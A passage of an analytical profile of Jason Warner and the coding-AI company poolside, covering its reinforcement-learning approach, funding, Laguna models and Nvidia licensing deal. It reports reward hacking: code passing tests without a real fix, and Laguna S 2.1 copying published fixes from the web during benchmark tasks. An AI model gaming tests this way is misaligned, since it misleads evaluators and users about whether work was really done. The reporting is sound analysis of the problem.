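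If all eight attempts had passed or all eight had failed, each score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Task difficulty therefore matters a great deal. Kant said in Newcomer's *Software as the Shortcut to AGI* (2025) that the challenge was to create tasks that stretch the model without being impossible.

### Objections and replies

Code can pass its tests without solving the problem. In the calendar example, one of the two successful attempts might have sorted the dates, while the other just returned the right order for the dates in the test. Both would score +0.75, so training would encourage the trick as strongly as the real repair. Automatic feedback covers only what somebody thought to check, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they claim that it always shows whether a model is right.

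Warner has partly answered this. He told Dare to Disrupt that correctness was the most important challenge in the field, and guessed that AI-written code was about 80% right at the time. He wanted faster verification, and wanted the checks that companies run before a release to move into the models. Poolside would also use human feedback. More and better checks make cheating harder, though a model can learn to satisfy any fixed set of them. He saw the same problem in public benchmarks, whose scores he dismissed because developers train on the answers.

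In the 2025 conference talk, Kant asked poolside's coding agent to translate a small database program from Ada, an old language still used in defence, into the newer language Rust. The agent wrote about 1,150 lines and ran its own tests. When Warner asked whether the program worked, Kant successfully created a table, added a record and read it back. That was a fair check for a stage demonstration, but it could not show that the new program behaved like the old one in every case, which a customer with a satellite in orbit would need to know.

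Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, made a more general complaint on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He called reinforcement learning terrible, though he thought the alternatives were much worse. One weakness, as in the calendar example, is that a single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which lines contributed to it, so training also rewards any useless steps in a successful attempt.

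Skill at coding may also fail to carry over to other work. Warner's best evidence that it does carry over comes from other laboratories. He told AI Native Dev that general-purpose models improved at reasoning and logic when their developers added code to the training data. He also asks poolside's models about obscure programming languages, such as Pony and Crystal, to see whether they can apply an idea where they have seen few examples. These questions only test transfer from one kind of programming to another, so they are weak evidence of transfer to fields such as medicine or law.

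Warner told AI Native Dev that a great basketball player would still lose at pickleball to specialists with less athletic talent, and that no single system would ever be best at everything. This is a good argument for building a coding model, but a poor one for expecting such a model to become generally intelligent, as he does. By late 2025 the founders were describing their models as useful well beyond programming. Kant called them emotionally intelligent and good at bedtime stories, and Warner hoped to supply companies such as Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. Neither gave test results for such work.

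The commercial bet has fared worse than the technical one. In 2024 Warner told Dare to Disrupt that software was a more important field for AI than general-purpose models. He said AI built for software would spread into general use, and that people were wrong to assume general-purpose AI would take over software. As of late 2026, the leading coding models are general-purpose ones from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

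He had allowed for this possibility, telling AI Native Dev that focus helps only between models of roughly similar strength, and that a specialised model the size of GPT-2 could never catch a general-purpose GPT-5. He said anyone who thought focus was enough would be "dead wrong". The larger companies also adopted the method meant to set poolside apart. Kant said in 2025 that combining reinforcement learning with language models had felt like one of the most contrarian ideas in the world during poolside's first 18 months, and no longer did. The founders recognised early the value of training on code that a computer can check, but the idea worked just as well for companies with more computing power, which could use it without giving up general-purpose models.

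### Risk, jobs and oversight

"The Terminator scenario with AI is not a real one," Warner told Dare to Disrupt in August 2024. He gave no argument for this and did not define the scenario, which usually means machines turning on humanity. He thought the subject distracted people from harm that was already happening. His example was X, formerly Twitter, where he believed, without offering figures, that AI-driven bots produced much of the abuse and that most users did not realise it.

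His other concern was work, and he expected software jobs to change dramatically but not disappear. People once wrote every line of code, and then AI began to assist developers. He expected AI to take the lead later, with developers assisting. Eventually, he expected almost anyone to be able to direct it, and the number of people able to create software to grow from about 100 million to billions. He told SuperDataScience that 90% of people would be able to produce 90% of software by describing what they wanted.

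He was less reassuring about some groups. He thought jobs that consist of clicking through other companies' business software would disappear, and that programmers who refused to use AI were already becoming obsolete. In early 2024 he also said that AI assistants were like power tools for senior developers but could be disastrous for junior ones. He still expected developers to need the fundamentals, because somebody has to understand the system when it breaks.

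Warner thinks AI systems should earn more freedom gradually. In 2024 he told AI Native Dev that models should show their working, as pupils do in mathematics, and that the industry was asking people to trust answers without it. He expected developers to hide the working again once people had learned to trust it. Hiding it is risky, because a system that has been reliable on familiar tasks may still fail on a new one, and a person might notice the failure by reading the working.

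By November 2025, poolside had spent a year working with government and defence customers, and Warner's emphasis had moved to permissions. He said an agent working for such customers could not have both access to a data source and the freedom to act as it liked, and its operators had to restrict it tightly. In the demonstration, poolside's software asked for approval before running a test command. AI Engineer's profile of Warner also mentions his insistence on human oversight. He presented these limits mainly as what sensitive customers need to feel comfortable, and did not connect them with any wider danger from AI. Regulation hardly comes up in these interviews.

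## poolside from 2023 to 2026 and his present role

Poolside started slowly. Neither founder came from an AI laboratory, and Kant recalled in a July 2026 Latent Space interview, *Inside the Model Factory*, that they had to work out how to train models from a few published papers. When the company had about five people, it spent three weeks finding one fault in its training code. It decided not to hire researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the founders expected strong competition for talent. Poolside became fully remote, a way of working Warner had known since Canonical, and later opened offices in Paris and London.

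After its $26 million seed round, poolside's next large round was a $500 million Series B in October 2024, which Nvidia joined, according to *Nvidia is reportedly investing up to $1 billion in Poolside*. Reportify's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Drops Up To $1B On Poolside* gives the company's value that year as $3 billion. YesPress, a site of company profiles, puts the total raised before Nvidia's next investment at $626 million. The seed round and Series B account for $526 million of that, so poolside probably raised the other $100 million between the two rounds.

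Poolside's first product came out at about the same time as the Series B. MEXC describes the business as automating programming for government and defence. Sacra, which profiles private companies, says poolside also serves large firms with strict security requirements. It reports that poolside placed research engineers with customers to maintain the models and measure their return on investment. Sacra also lists two risks: these cautious customers may be slow to buy, and general-purpose models may catch up with poolside's specialised ones. The public could not try poolside's models until April 2026.

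### The $2 billion round and the lost cluster

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that poolside was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, four times its 2024 valuation. Nvidia would invest at least $500 million, and up to $1 billion if poolside raised the rest of the round. Reportify, citing the same Bloomberg story, adds that investors had already committed more than $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing shareholders. Nvidia was financing several similar laboratories, all of which needed its chips. Palazzolo notes in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia supplied $800 million of Reflection AI's $2 billion round that same month.

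Poolside needed the $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s, Nvidia chips for training and running large models, due to start running in January 2026. In an August 2026 letter, it told its investors that it had had six weeks to find the money. "We didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster," it wrote, as quoted in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Under the reported terms, half of Nvidia's money depended on the other investors, so even a small shortfall would have been expensive. It is unclear how much of the October pledges poolside received.

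The price works out at $50,000 a chip. Poolside had trained its largest model of 2025 on 6,144 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, so the new cluster would have had more than six times as many chips. Poolside claimed in the letter that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough to build a model that rivalled the best, which nobody can test now. It also told investors that the leading models of 2027 would need a cluster far more than ten times larger, and that data-centre space and contracted computing power were scarce, as well as money. On that reasoning, raising the same $2 billion a few months late would not have made poolside competitive again.

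Poolside had meanwhile planned a data-centre campus in Texas. According to YesPress, it was to be two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. A headline collected by Distill Intelligence's *Poolside announces deployment on Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA* describes talks with Google and other cloud providers to "revive" the plan, which suggests it had run into trouble. In January 2026 poolside moved its data-centre business into a separate firm, Poolside Infrastructure Company. By August, according to TNW, that firm was building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas and had hired its own chief executive and chief financial officer. This site may be the first stage of the original plan or a reduced version of it.

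### The Laguna models

At the beginning of 2026, around the time they lost the cluster, Kant and Warner reconsidered whether to give their models away. Kant told Latent Space that he would rather live in a world with 100 companies building foundation models than one with five, even if poolside were one of the five. He acknowledged that the decision was easier for a company that was not at the frontier, and that they did not yet know how to make a business out of it.

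The first results came out on 28 April. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026) announced the release of two models, along with a coding agent called pool and an online workspace for building applications called Shimmer. Pool carries out software tasks over many steps. XS.2 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. M.1 was at first available only through poolside and its partners, but poolside later published its weights.

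Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A model's total size determines how much memory it needs, and the size of the active part largely determines the cost of running it. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved and come from poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, published on 25 May 2026. In the two SWE-bench tests, a model must solve programming problems in existing software projects. In Terminal-Bench, it must complete tasks by typing commands.

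| Model | Parameters in billions, total and active | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | 225.8 and 23.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 and 13 | 79.0 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 79.6 | Not given | 59.1 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 33.4 and 3 | 69.9 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 and 3 | 73.4 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | 73.3 | 39.5 | 29.8 |

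Poolside called both models "competitive" with the best open models of their size, which is generous. M.1 scored below DeepSeek-V4-Flash on every test despite using nearly twice as many active parameters, and XS.2 scored below Qwen3.6, a Chinese model released the same month, on every test. M.1 did beat Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral, on every test. The comparison also leaves out the strongest closed models, as it includes Anthropic's middle and small models, Sonnet and Haiku, but not its largest.

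The speed of XS.2's development was more impressive. The model went from the start of training to release in five weeks. Kant and Warner described M.1, which poolside had trained in 2025, as a generation behind it. About 60 people had built the two models.

Laguna S 2.1 followed on 21 July, 60 days after its training began on 4,096 H200s. It has 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and poolside released its weights immediately. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) compares it with the leading models of that month. DeepSWE, the last column in the table, tests models on longer programming tasks that are hard to solve partially.

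| Model | Parameters in billions, total and active | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | 88.8 | 73.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 and 50 | 88.3 | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 88.0 | 70.0 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 and 8 | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1,600 and 49 | 64.0 | 9.0 |

Poolside was still a long way behind the leaders, and further behind on the harder test. But S 2.1 was very good for its size. It beat a DeepSeek model more than thirteen times as large on both tests, and a compressed version of S 2.1 fits on a single desktop machine. With extended reasoning switched off, its DeepSWE score falls from 40.4 to 16.5.

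These comparisons are approximate because poolside ran its model in its own agent software, with time limits of five or six hours, and took most of the other models' scores from their developers or public leaderboards. It published a record of every attempt in the final tests, so outsiders can check the work.

Those records matter because S 2.1 had learned to look up answers instead of working them out. Late in training, poolside's checks flagged more than half of its attempts on the SWE-bench tests. The model was searching the web for the project behind a task and copying the published fix, a milder version of the trick in the calendar example. Poolside pointed out that a working programmer might reasonably do the same, but it invalidates the test. Telling the model not to use solutions found online brought the rate below 2% on most tests, but didn't work on two others.

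Poolside also announced in July that it had started training a larger Laguna model the week before. A month later, Nvidia offered jobs to most of the people who were expected to finish the model.

### What Nvidia paid for

According to Forkast, Newcomer reported on 20 August 2026 that poolside had told its investors about the Nvidia agreement in a letter. The agreement has three parts, worth $7 billion in all.

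The largest is $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory, poolside's internal software for building and training models. A researcher describes an experiment in code, and a scheduler finds available chips and starts the job, usually in less than a minute. The system records every input, so staff can trace a finished model back to its training documents, and it tests the model during training. The team can add a helpful change to the next large model by altering a setting. AI agents also design and run some of the experiments. Kant told Latent Space that fewer than 70 researchers ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month this way, which is at least 140 each.

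The licence is non-exclusive, so poolside still owns the software and may license it to others. It plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. That is nearly ten times the $626 million it had raised before the October 2025 round, although counting later investments would lower the ratio.

Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 employees. According to Gear Live, they would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. It is unclear how many accepted.

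Finally, Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in poolside, valuing it at $12 billion before the investment and $13 billion after. The deal would give Nvidia about 8% of the company, on top of the shares it already held. The $12 billion valuation is the same as in October 2025, before poolside lost the cluster and much of its staff, but it is unclear whether it includes the $6 billion that poolside intends to pay out. If it does, Nvidia valued the remaining business at about $6 billion. By contrast, Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 for a licence and staff from the chip company Groq, and what remained of Groq was worth $3.5 billion the following August.

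Poolside insisted in the letter that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", the industry term for buying a company mainly to get its staff. The first claim is correct, since Nvidia did not buy the company and, as far as the published terms show, would hold only a minority of the shares. Poolside keeps its software, its name and a billion dollars to spend. In an ordinary acquihire the founders go to the buyer with their team, but poolside's founders stayed.

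The second half is much harder to defend. Kant had said in July that poolside had fewer than 115 people in engineering and research combined, so 109 offers would cover nearly all of them if they went to those teams. Nvidia gets the software and the people who know how to use it. Another company could also license the Model Factory, but it might have trouble finding anyone at poolside to explain it. The payment also works like the proceeds of a sale, because it goes to the investors rather than into the next product. The Information's Amir Efrati wrote that it was not clear why Nvidia would pay so much for the licence. The price would make more sense if part of it was for the team.

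A licence has a legal advantage over buying a company outright, which can bring a review by competition authorities. Nvidia had used the same arrangement with Groq and with Enfabrica, a hardware start-up. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, a South Korean news report, mentions that the poolside deal could revive criticism in the US Congress that such agreements exist to avoid merger review. That alone does not make the deal improper, and poolside had good reason to accept it. The company could no longer afford to compete at the frontier, and its investors would get their money back several times over. But "acquihire" fairly describes what happened to the model-building side of the company.

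Poolside told its investors that it was "not ready to share the updated vision" for what remains of the company, but it described its reasoning. It expects open models to make human-level ability cheap and widely available. It divides valuable problems into those limited by intelligence, such as software and accounting, and those limited by experiments, such as curing cancer, where even brilliant researchers must wait for real-world results. It expects profits to come from the experiments and software to become "a low margin commodity". This reverses Warner's earlier plan to fund the pursuit of AGI from software sales. The new argument is plausible, but poolside does not explain what advantage a company with few remaining researchers would have in running experiments.

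### Warner's title and duties

At first, Warner was poolside's sole chief executive and Kant was its chief technology officer, a title Kant still has in an undated World Economic Forum profile. Interviews and profiles from 2023 and 2024 give Warner's title as chief executive. By 17 September 2025 he was co-chief executive, the title Atlassian (2025) used when it announced his appointment to its board. The company does not seem to have announced the change, and some profiles, including Bridgewater's, still give his old title.

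Warner and Kant both signed the April 2026 model release as co-chief executives, and Latent Space introduced Kant with that title in July. In August, TNW called Kant "chief executive", and Open Source For You called him "CEO" and Warner only "co-founder". These titles are probably shorthand, since neither outlet reported that Warner had stepped down, and Open Source For You wrote that the founders would continue to lead the company.

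Kant and Warner's division of work is clearer than their titles. Poolside's May 2026 technical report lists Kant under research and engineering and Warner under partnerships and delivery. Kant also gave the detailed interview about how the models worked. Warner had spent much of his career running engineering, but by then he was apparently responsible for poolside's customers and partner companies. That fits his talk in late 2025 about what government and defence customers would accept.

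Warner's job is harder to describe after the Nvidia agreement. Reports of the letter say three founders are staying, although most accounts of poolside name only two. Gear Live confirms that Kant and Warner are both among those staying. No later change of title seems to have become public by early December 2026, so co-founder and co-chief executive remains the best-supported description. His daily work now depends on a plan that the founders had not disclosed in August.

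### Board seats

Warner has also joined the boards of three other companies.

| Company | Business | Start | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress.io | Tools for testing web applications | May 2019 | Board member |
| Bridgewater Associates | Investment management | January 2024 | Outside director on the operating board |
| Atlassian | Software for teamwork | 1 October 2025 | Independent director |

The Bridgewater date comes from Bridgewater's website, though other accounts put it in late 2023. It is unclear whether he still sits on the Cypress.io board.

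Atlassian is the only one of the three that is publicly traded. Fintool, which compiles data on listed companies, reports that he sits on Atlassian's compensation and leadership development committee and that the board judged him independent under Nasdaq rules. Atlassian's *Our people* lists him among ten directors, including the founders, Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar.
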